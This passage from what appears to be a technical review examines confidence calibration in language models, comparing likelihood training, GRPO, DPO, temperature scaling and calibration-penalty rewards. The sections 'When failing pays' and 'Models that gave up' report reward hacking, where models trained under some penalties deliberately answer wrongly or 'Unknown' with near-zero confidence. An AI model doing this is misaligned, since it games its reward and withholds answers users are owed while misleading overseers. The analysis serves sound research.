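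Even on that reading, the paper doesn't show that calibration improved. It reports no ECE, and its Honesty Score would be the average absolute error, which can fall while ECE rises. The score also fell by almost the same amount, 0.070 to 0.074, in all nine combinations, although the models' starting accuracies ranged from 62.8% to 72.3%.

Other figures in the paper are inconsistent. In the ablation, the full method reaches 80.2% accuracy on the receipts dataset SROIE, but the best of the three models in the main results reaches 73.4%. The ablation's 68.3% on InfographicsVQA matches none of the three models' main results. The stated settings are m = 0.3, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.7, but the test of different settings lists the full method's results at m = 0.5, λ₁ = 0.10 and λ₂ = 0.05, and includes no λ₁ above 0.20.

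The paper also reports results for training on one dataset and testing on another. A model trained on InfographicsVQA reaches 78.9% accuracy on SpDocVQA, higher than the 75.9% for a model trained on SpDocVQA itself. The text describes these figures as accuracy at detecting made-up answers, which is a different task. The cross-dataset results include only accuracy and F1, another measure of correct classification, so they don't show whether calibration transfers between datasets.

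## Relying on ordinary likelihood training and later rescaling

Weighted losses, scoring-rule rewards and pair losses all add to ordinary likelihood training. The opposing view is that cross-entropy is enough because it is already a proper scoring rule. On this view, models lose calibration in later stages of training, and developers can restore it with another round of likelihood training or by rescaling the model's confidence with one fitted number.

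### When likelihood training calibrates claims

Cross-entropy favours accurate probabilities for tokens, but users care about claims, and one claim can have many wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues studied whether calibration on tokens leads to calibration on meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 0.7.

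Their explanation starts from a model that has confidence 0.7 on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Suppose we multiply the probability of every wording of its top answer by 6/7, and that of everything else by 4/3. The loss rises by ln(7/6) = 0.154 when the top answer is right and falls by ln(4/3) = 0.288 when it is wrong, so on average it changes by

0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

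Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They then assume, without a full proof, that likelihood training finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

A model writes one token at a time, so to make all the "Paris" answers less likely, it needs some estimate, before the first token, of how likely it is to answer Paris. Such an estimate is plausible for a question about a capital city, but not for a long calculation, where the result depends on steps the model has yet to write.

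More than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters fit this account. Nearly all base models, which are only pre-trained, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small ones did about as well as large ones. When they reasoned first, they became underconfident in mathematics, because their most common answer was almost always right but was often only slightly more common than the other sampled answers. Many of the chat versions were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version further trained with DPO.

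Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why base models don't become overconfident as image classifiers do. Developers stop training a language model before its loss on held-out text starts to rise, but they often keep training a classifier past that point because its accuracy is still improving.

The result covers only questions that resemble the training data, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold for common misconceptions. It also needs many samples per question and doesn't cover stated confidence. The explanation no longer applies after later training, which most assistants people use have gone through, or when a model reasons before it answers, as many of them do.

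### How reinforcement learning and DPO concentrate probability

Take a set of questions with two possible answers, A and B, where A is right 60% of the time and the model cannot tell which questions are which. Let *a* be the probability it gives to A. Cross-entropy is smallest at a = 0.6. Reinforcement learning on correctness pays, on average,

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a

which keeps rising until a = 1. Always answering A is the best way to be right, but the model's probability for A then no longer indicates how often A is right.

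Developers usually add a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Xie and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001. At that weight, the optimum for this example still multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.2/0.001), or e^200, so the penalty barely limits the concentration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that average confidence on AIME 2024 problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 while Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics with GRPO. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximising expected reward can leave most of the probability on a single output.

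DPO has a different weakness. Its loss depends only on how much training changes the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose these probabilities start at 0.2 and 0.1. Moving them to 0.4 and 0.1 doubles the ratio from 2 to 4, and so does moving them to 0.1 and 0.025. The loss is the same in both cases, although the preferred response becomes twice as likely in the first and half as likely in the second.

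The ratio can also become extreme. If people prefer the first response 70% of the time, the DPO loss is smallest when β × ln(ratio) = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. With β = 0.05, the value Xie and colleagues used, the ratio is about 23 million. If every comparison favours the same response, the loss has no minimum.

### A proper reward that GRPO distorts

The concentration in the A-and-B example comes from the reward, so a proper scoring rule should prevent it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that it may not when models are trained with GRPO. They trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes, with the logarithmic score as the reward. One task used artificial data with known probabilities. The other used results from real experiments, and Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in cells.

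| Training algorithm | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. GRPO does nearly the same but then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this normalisation causes the problem.

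Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half of a group of predictions are 0.7 and half are 0.9. If the outcome is yes, the 0.9 predictions score 0.126 above the group's average. If it is no, they score 0.549 below it. On average they lose:

0.7 × 0.126 − 0.3 × 0.549 = −0.077

The standard deviations in the two cases are also 0.126 and 0.549, so after division the scores are +1 and −1, and the average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Training now reinforces the overconfident prediction, because dividing removes the large penalty for a confident error and only the more frequent outcome matters. On the artificial data, GRPO drove predictions to the highest or lowest value available.

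Here the whole group shares one outcome, so the divisor changes with the outcome. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, as it can in RLCR, the same divisor applies to both, so the distortion should be smaller.

These results qualify the claim by Xie and colleagues that reinforcement learning is fundamentally at odds with calibration. PPO produced good calibration with a proper reward, and calibration depends on both the reward and the details of the algorithm.

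### One model, three kinds of further training

Xie and colleagues compared supervised training, GRPO and DPO directly by using each to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a chat model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. All three runs used the same seven tasks, 5,000 examples per task and 1,600 training steps.

Four tasks have fixed labels: yes-or-no questions about a passage, common-sense questions, news topics and sentence completion. For these, confidence is the normalised probability of the label. The other three tasks are school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia questions with and without retrieved documents. For these, confidence is the normalised probability of "Yes" when the model judges its own answer.

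The supervised copy learned from the original labels for the first four tasks. For mathematics and trivia, it learned from correct answers that the model itself had written, which kept its style of reasoning intact. Training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K cut accuracy there from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. The training data also included right and wrong answers, each with the matching "Yes" or "No" verdict.

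| Qwen3-4B, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training cut ECE by almost four fifths and improved the ranking. Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their averages support this only for DPO's AUROC. ECE fell under both methods, mostly because accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points while confidence stayed near its maximum.

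The trivia questions without documents show the contrast better. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence and divided them into tenths.

| Tenth, from lowest confidence | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: accuracy | Supervised: confidence | Supervised: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.00 | 14% | 0.12 | 5% |
| 3rd | 0.00 | 17% | 0.23 | 15% |
| 5th | 0.01 | 44% | 0.46 | 44% |
| 6th | 0.96 | 67% | 0.64 | 64% |
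| 8th | 1.00 | 89% | 0.86 | 91% |
| 10th | 1.00 | 96% | 0.94 | 98% |

Under GRPO, confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as accuracy passes one half. Xie and colleagues call this interesting but don't derive it. It follows from the reward, which paid 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model says "Yes" with probability *c*, the expected reward is

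pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)

This is 1 minus the expected absolute error, so the best confidence again switches from 0 to 1 at p = 0.5.

The smoother confidence gives an operator more control over how often a model retrieves documents. Xie and colleagues had the models fetch documents for a trivia question only when confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's retrieval rate only from 25% to 31%, but increased the supervised model's rate from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the supervised model retrieved documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from always retrieving.

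The evidence for ordinary likelihood training is weaker than these figures suggest. The test questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the training questions, so it is unclear whether the repair extends beyond those tasks. The supervised copy also had explicit calibration training for mathematics and trivia, because cross-entropy on the "Yes" and "No" verdicts is the logarithmic score applied to confidence. This training needs each answer to be marked right or wrong, just as the probes and rewards in earlier sections do.

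The experiment also doesn't isolate the cause of the original overconfidence, because every copy started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues note that nearly all modern models go through that stage, but GLM4-9B, another open model they tested, had an ECE of only 0.016 to 0.037 on three of the four label tasks without any repair. The DPO comparison is also flawed because the rejected response for mathematics and trivia was an empty string. Those pairs taught the model to prefer a right answer over no answer, but not over a wrong one.

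### Temperature scaling

In a 2017 paper, Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling, the correction that takes the least work. The method divides all of a model's output scores by one number, *T*. A *T* above 1 lowers confidence and a *T* below 1 raises it. Developers choose the value that gives the smallest cross-entropy on labelled examples kept out of training.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers with a confidence of 0.90 on every held-out question, but is right on only 75% of them. Its log-odds are ln 9 = 2.20 and should be ln 3 = 1.10, so the temperature is T = 2. This temperature also lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.91 and one of 0.60 to 0.55.

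With two answers, this cannot change which questions the model is more confident about. Let *d* be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the other one. Confidence after scaling is

c = σ(d / T)

Dividing every *d* by the same positive *T* keeps the questions in the same order, including any ties. Because σ is strictly increasing, ranking them by confidence gives that order too. AUROC depends only on this order, so rescaling changes neither AUROC nor the chosen answers.

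With three or more possible answers, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 on one question and 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01 on another. It is more confident on the first, but at T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.49, making it more confident on the second. The chosen answer to each question stays the same.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, 2025) applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the yes-or-no task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Temperature scaling lowered average ECE on all six datasets, by at most 24%, without changing the quality of the matches. The gains were modest partly because ECE was already low, between 0.004 and 0.055. Temperature scaling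 adjusts every prediction with the same number, so it can reduce the average gap between confidence and accuracy while making some confidence levels worse. On one set of product records, ECE fell from 0.019 to 0.015, but a measure that gives more weight to large gaps rose from 0.056 to 0.063.

### Low calibration error with a poor ranking

The gains can be much larger on a badly overconfident model. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B (extended for Arabic), on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice medical exam questions. Mariya fitted the temperature on a random half of each question set, measured ECE on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

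| Model and questions | Accuracy | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 8.7 | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 10.9 | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 3.4 | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 5.7 | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.579 |

A single temperature removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. There is only one AUROC column because rescaling doesn't change AUROC here. Mariya ranked answers by the gap between the two highest scores, and dividing every score by *T* shrinks all these gaps in proportion, so their order stays the same.

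Jais's low ECE on the Arabic questions means very little, because the model comes close to giving every answer the same confidence. In one of the splits, 98% of the scaled confidences fell into two neighbouring bins, with averages of 0.27 and 0.33. Guessing would be right 24% of the time. If Jais answered only the fifth of the Arabic questions on which it was most confident, its error rate would fall from 69% to 54%. Under the same rule, Qwen's error rate on the English questions would fall from 44% to 10%.

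Scaling also lowered confidence where it should have stayed high. Jais's 61 most confident English answers in that split were right 79% of the time, but their average confidence after scaling was 0.53.

The two question sets differ in subject and level, so the gaps between the English and Arabic results don't show an effect of language. The best temperature depends on the question set as well as the model. For Jais, it was 3.4 on one set and 5.7 on the other.

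### The reply from those who train for calibration

Those different temperatures support the main objection to rescaling, that it needs labelled examples from the setting where people will use the model. A hospital can collect a few hundred labelled answers, but the developer of a general assistant doesn't know what users will ask. If the developer fits one temperature to a mixture of questions, the model can look calibrated on average while staying miscalibrated on particular groups of questions. Training for calibration also needs labelled answers, so it avoids this objection only if what the model learns carries over to other questions.

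Rescaling a model's answer probabilities with a temperature also doesn't change what the model writes, such as a statement that it is 95% sure. A developer can adjust the stated numbers with a separate formula, but this requires software between the model and the reader, and it wouldn't change an assured tone.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach add that after a model reasons step by step, the probability of its final answer mostly reflects agreement with that reasoning. If the reasoning leads to 42, the model will give 42 a probability near 1 whether or not the steps were sound. Temperature scaling cannot separate the sound cases from the unsound ones if both have the same probability.

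*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives another reason to favor training, which is that reinforcement learning usually carries over better to unfamiliar data and causes less forgetting. But it notes that training on a proper score alone can improve calibration while reducing accuracy.

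## Does training for calibration make the answers worse?

Researchers disagree about whether a model has to lose accuracy to become calibrated. Damani and colleagues' RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward, lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by only 0.9 points. Later work with the same reward reports larger losses. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports a loss of 2.0 points in mathematics. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained to answer questions with a search engine reached 22.3% accuracy, compared with 43.1% when only correctness was rewarded.

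The model may still be as able as it was before a drop like that. A model that replies "Unknown" to every question with 0% confidence has an ECE and a Brier score of zero, the best possible score on both. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this behaviour confidence reward hacking. The model gives deliberately wrong or empty answers with near-zero confidence because this increases its reward.

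### When failing pays

Take a question that the model would get right with probability *p* if it tried. Under a proper scoring rule its best policy is to state c = p. If the reward is 1 for a right answer minus *k* times the Brier penalty, the best expected reward is

p − k × p(1 − p)

With k = 1 this is p², which rises from p = 0 to p = 1, so the model always gains by trying harder. With k = 2 it is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. A model with a 40% chance of being right then expects −0.08 if it tries and states 40% confidence, but gets 0 if it writes nonsense and states zero confidence.

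A logarithmic penalty with full weight makes failure the higher-scoring option on more questions. If the model's chance of answering correctly is *p*, its best expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which stays below the zero earned by certain failure until *p* reaches about 0.65. Without any reward for correctness, the Brier penalty leaves −p(1 − p), so certain failure scores as well as certain success and is much easier to achieve.

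There is a quicker test. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence *c* and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The best expected reward is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), and its slope is

f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)]

The bracket is zero because c = p is the optimum. Trying harder therefore never lowers the reward if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence. Under a proper rule, as confidence increases, the reward for a right answer, *f*, never falls and the reward for a wrong answer, *g*, never rises, so we only need to check this condition at confidences near zero.

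The table lists the rewards the paper tested. In the last two rows, A = (k + 1) ln(k + 1) − k and B = k − ln(k + 1).

| Reward | If right, f(c) | If wrong, g(c) | Failing pays when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | never |
| Brier penalty alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 1 |
| Log penalty alone | ln c | ln(1 − c) | 1 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | never |
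| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 0.50 |
| Correctness and log, weight 1 | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | 0.65 |
| Correctness and log, weight 0.19 | 1 + 0.19 ln c | 0.19 ln(1 − c) | 0.01 |
| Brier–log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | never |
| Overconfidence-k | [(k + 1) ln(ck + 1) − ck] / A | [ln(ck + 1) − ck] / A | never |
| Underconfidence-k | [kc + ln(1 − kc/(k + 1))] / B | [kc + (k + 1) ln(1 − kc/(k + 1))] / B | never |

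### Models that gave up

The researchers trained three small open models, Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. They used two mathematics sets (BigMath and DeepMath-103K), HotpotQA, and a modified HotpotQA from which they had removed two source texts per question at random. Only Qwen 2.5 3B went through all four. Its accuracy on easy and hard questions was:

| Reward | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
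|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4% | 32.3% | 53.1% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier or log penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log, weight 1 | 93.9% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier, weight 2 | 95.3% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Log, weight 0.19 | 95.0% | 31.4% | 53.3% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Brier, weight 1 | 95.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
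| Brier–log hybrid | 95.1% | 31.7% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

With no reward for correctness, the model stopped answering almost entirely. Rewarding Doubt avoids this because its reward trains only the confidence.

On the modified HotpotQA, the model trained with the doubled Brier penalty lost 54% of its right answers on hard questions but only 16% on easy ones. The derivation predicts this difference, since failing increases the expected reward only where success is unlikely. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. The log penalty reduced accuracy more, as its higher threshold implies.

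The theory explains the other two mathematics results less well. On BigMath's hard questions, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, although the model gets only a third of them right. On DeepMath, accuracy collapsed even on the easy questions. The correctness-trained model gets 53.1% of those right, so honest attempts at that level would earn an average reward of at least 2 × 0.531² − 0.531 = 0.03, because 2p² − p is convex. Giving up on all of them earns at most zero, so it was not the best policy. Giving up may have earned more than trying early in training, when the model was less accurate, and the model may then have stopped producing attempts that training could reward. The researchers leave open when hacking sets in.

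Selective failure is also easy to miss if a developer tracks only overall accuracy, which may rise during training even as the model gets worse at the hard questions.

Developers sometimes want a model to refuse when its confidence is low, and the paper shows how to build a reward that encourages this. Doubling the Brier penalty encourages it unintentionally, and the model then withholds answers that would have been right 40% of the time.

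### Clipping, and a choice of safe rewards

The log penalty fails the test because a right answer with near-zero confidence has an unboundedly low reward. With weight *k*, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one only if

c ≥ 1 / (1 + e^(1/k))

For k = 1 this bound is 0.27, which is too high to be a practical minimum for confidence. For k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, it is 1/203. Developers can reduce the weight to this value and clip confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203, which loses almost no precision. In the experiments, the lowest confidence the model could state was 1/202, and there is no sign of hacking in the table. Clipping at 1/203 without reducing the weight would not have been enough to prevent it.

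The safe rewards still penalize mistakes in confidence differently, and the paper arranges them from an overconfident end to an underconfident end. The table gives the expected reward lost by misstating confidence when the true probability is 0.7.

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Brier, weight 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
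| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Correctness-only training has no preference between the two mistakes. It stands at the overconfident end because the Overconfidence-k reward approaches it as *k* grows.

A model that reached the optimum would state 0.7 under any of the other four, so the order matters only because real training stops before that point. The order predicts the results. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 3B was most overconfident after correctness-only training, slightly less overconfident after training with Overconfidence-1000, and well calibrated after training with the Brier reward or the hybrid. The trend also appears on the other datasets and models, except for Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many answers had an invalid format.

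The cautious rewards can lower accuracy even though they never reward failure. The researchers describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to accuracy under correctness-only training, but on DeepMath's easy questions the hybrid reached 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for correctness-only training. This is probably because the hybrid gives little extra reward for being right when confidence is low. At a confidence of 0.2, a right answer scores 1 point more than a wrong one under correctness-only training, 0.40 more under the Brier reward and 0.22 more under the hybrid.

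### A safe reward that still did harm

This weakness may also explain the losses in the search experiments. Xuan and colleagues trained three Qwen models to look up answers in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, using questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions (NQ). Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Model and questions | Correctness only | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 1/3 | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
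| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ | 43.1%, 0.53 | 22.3%, 0.09 | 44.5%, 0.31 | 45.5%, 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 27.4%, 0.70 | 24.3%, 0.15 | 28.5%, 0.33 | 29.2%, 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | 61.1%, 0.36 | 65.2%, 0.22 | 67.7%, 0.28 | 69.3%, 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 54.8%, 0.42 | 48.7%, 0.33 | 52.8%, 0.37 | 56.8%, 0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B, NQ | 45.7%, 0.45 | 28.5%, 0.12 | 44.2%, 0.27 | 45.5%, 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 46.6%, 0.41 | 36.6%, 0.18 | 45.0%, 0.28 | 45.9%, 0.27 |

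The Brier reward with weight 1 lowered accuracy in five of the six rows. In the first row, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.091 and an AUROC of 0.941. A model would produce exactly these figures if it stated 100% confidence on 31% of the questions and 0% on the rest, and got all the rest wrong. The trained model had apparently given up on many questions it could have answered.

The proof that this reward is safe assumes that the model states its true probability of being correct, *p*. But models start out overconfident, and the expected reward for stating confidence *c* is 2pc − c², which is negative when *c* is more than twice *p*. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B with a search tool answered 22% of HotpotQA questions correctly and stated about 91% confidence on its errors. At that accuracy, answering with 91% confidence earns −0.43 on average, while answering "Unknown" earns 0. Stating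 22% confidence would earn 0.05, but a model that first learns to answer "Unknown" can get stuck there, because at zero confidence a right answer earns no more than a wrong one.

Nobody has tested this explanation, but the results fit it. The average reward under this scheme is accuracy minus the Brier score. On NQ, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.132 after training on this reward, while the margin-separated model would have averaged 0.152. The margin-separated model would have scored higher in five of the six rows, so training usually failed to find a better policy that the model was capable of.

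The same reward did little harm in the experiments without a search tool, but the reason is harder to identify. Those researchers also turned off standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, a step that Bereket and Leskovec showed can distort a proper reward. No experiment separates the effect of turning off this division from the effect of having no search tool.

The margin-separated reward guarantees that being right always pays:

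1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) if the answer is right

−β₂c² if it is wrong

Under Xuan and colleagues' reward, a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. When β₁ = β₂ = β, this reward equals (1 + β) times the Brier reward with weight β/(1 + β), though they present it as a new design. Setting β = 1 therefore amounts to halving the Brier penalty. With unequal weights the reward is no longer proper, because the best confidence is β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)) instead of p.

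Compared with correctness-only training, it raised accuracy in four of the six rows and lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points in the other two. But its calibration was weaker, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.33.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* attributes the accuracy losses to a conflict between the goals of accuracy and calibration. A model tends to state higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong, so training an overconfident model to give fewer high-confidence responses also makes right responses rarer.

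The proof of this conflict treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although training changes accuracy too. RLCR's Brier penalty doesn't hold accuracy fixed. On its own, the penalty makes a right answer worth 2c − 1 more than a wrong one, where c is the model's confidence. This difference is positive when confidence is above 0.5, so the penalty increases an overconfident model's incentive to answer correctly. It works against accuracy only when confidence is below 0.5.

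DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation) removes the incentive for a model to fail on purpose. The model reasons, answers and then states its confidence. The correctness reward trains only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward trains only the confidence tokens. The model therefore isn't rewarded for giving a wrong answer just because it can easily predict that the answer is wrong.

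DCPO also gives confidence a steadier target by combining each response's mark with the success rate of its group. For a question the model gets right half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single mark and 0.18 for the average of eight.

On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 11.8%, matching GRPO with a correctness reward and beating RLCR by 4.3%. ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Separating the rewards removes the incentive to fail, but training for one goal can still affect the other because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence.

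### RL-ARC: confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee keep a single reward but have the model state two confidences, *c* in its answer and *r* in its reasoning. They start from RLCR's reward and subtract

λ₁(c − r)² if the answer is right

λ₂r² if it is wrong

The idea is that a model should be confident in an answer only if it is also confident in the steps that led to it. Each table cell gives accuracy and ECE on questions similar to the training data.

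| Model and training data | Correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1), mathematics | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3%, 0.43 | 54.7%, 0.07 | 55.1%, 0.06 |

In every row, RL-ARC loses 0.3 to 2.8 points of accuracy, less than RLCR does. Several of the differences are small. The mathematics average covers six benchmarks, two of them AIME sets with 30 problems each. If all six count equally, about three more correct AIME answers would account for the 1.7-point gap between RLCR and RL-ARC on Qwen2.5-7B.

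RL-ARC's reward doesn't explain its smaller loss of accuracy. If an answer has a true probability *p* of being correct and both weights equal λ, the reward is highest when the stated answer confidence is p / (1 + λp(1 − p)). For λ = 1 and *p* = 0.70, that is 0.58, so the reward is not proper. It also rewards improvement less than RLCR does on questions with *p* below one half. With only one of the two added terms, the best confidence is *p*. In an ablation on unfamiliar question sets, either term alone gave about the same accuracy as both together (47.1% and 47.5%, against 47.3%), while RLCR reached 46.0%.

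### What would settle the question for larger models

All these results come from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the problem could be better or worse in larger models. A stronger model has fewer questions on which it benefits from failing, but it may also be better at predicting which questions it will miss, and so better at failing selectively. Giving stronger models harder training questions would cancel the first effect.

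A direct test would train copies of one large model with different rewards: correctness only, correctness with Brier penalties of different weights, and separate rewards for the answer and the confidence. It would try each reward with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, then group questions by how often the model solved them before training and report accuracy for each group. Hacking under a doubled Brier penalty should show up mainly on questions the model had solved less than half the time. If training for calibration generally interferes with training for correctness, accuracy should fall on easy questions as well.

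Researchers could also return to the questions where the trained model stated near-zero confidence and require its best guess. If accuracy recovered, the model could still answer those questions but had not been doing so. If not, it had lost the ability or never gained it.

The test would have to be large, because several of the reported drops in accuracy are around one percentage point. At 60% accuracy, reliably detecting a one-point drop takes about 38,000 independent answers per method, fewer if the researchers compare the methods question by question. They would also have to repeat each training run, since two runs with the same reward can differ by a point by chance.

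## Does the model learn to recognise its errors or only to lower its confidence?

A model can reach an ECE of zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, without getting any better at picking out its wrong answers. The lower ECE may not carry over to other questions. For example, if a model that is right 60% of the time learns to always state 60% confidence instead of 90%, its ECE would rise from 0.05 to 0.25 on an easier set where it is right 85% of the time.

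Calibration training could shift the model's general level of confidence. It could also train the model to express a sign of likely error that it already has internally, such as wavering between several answers. Or it could teach the model something new about where it fails, for example that it gets most three-digit multiplications wrong.

| What training does | ECE on familiar questions | AUROC | Questions outside the training set |
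|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the level | Falls | Unchanged | ECE improves only if the model was about as overconfident there |
| Brings out an existing signal | Falls | Rises to about what a probe on the untrained model reaches | Better ranking carries over as far as the signal does |
| Teaches new knowledge of failures | Falls | Can rise further | Gains fade with distance from the training questions |

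ECE falls in all three cases, so a lower ECE doesn't show which one occurred. If AUROC rises, more than the overall level of confidence has changed. A ranking loss can raise AUROC without setting that level. The three effects can also occur together.

Earlier results show that training does more than change the model's overall level of confidence. For example, Rewarding Doubt raised AUROC on TriviaQA. A probe on the model's activations before this training achieved about 85% of that gain, so most of the information may already have been there. But the probe also learned from answers marked as correct or incorrect, so it could have learned which kinds of question the model tends to miss. To distinguish an existing signal from new knowledge, we need to test the model on topics that the training did not cover.

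### Ten models predicting their own accuracy

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) ran such a test on ten small open models. The models answered factual multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, so their errors came mostly from missing knowledge rather than a slip in a long chain of steps. Each model had to predict its accuracy before answering.

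They define accuracy on a single question as the probability the model gives to the correct option. They compare it with output consistency, which measures how far the probability is concentrated on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here *M* is the number of options and H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the model's probabilities. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, consistency is 0.88. Accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

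The researchers attached a linear probe to the end of each network and trained it, along with a small set of added weights, to predict accuracy. The loss was the squared error, which does not favour consistency over accuracy. They used five question sets: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and generated arithmetic, each in a four-option and a ten-option version, and MedMCQA (medical exams) with four options. Each test set consisted of whole topics kept out of training, such as philosophy, ophthalmology or easy multiplication. They chose the topics so that accuracy would be similar in training and testing, and they trained every model five times on each question set.

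On the held-out topics, the correlation between trained confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for stated confidence before training. These figures don't isolate the effect of training, because one comes from a probe and the other from a number the model wrote. It is more informative to ask whether the trained confidence follows accuracy or consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B with four options, the correlations were:

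| Held-out topics | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

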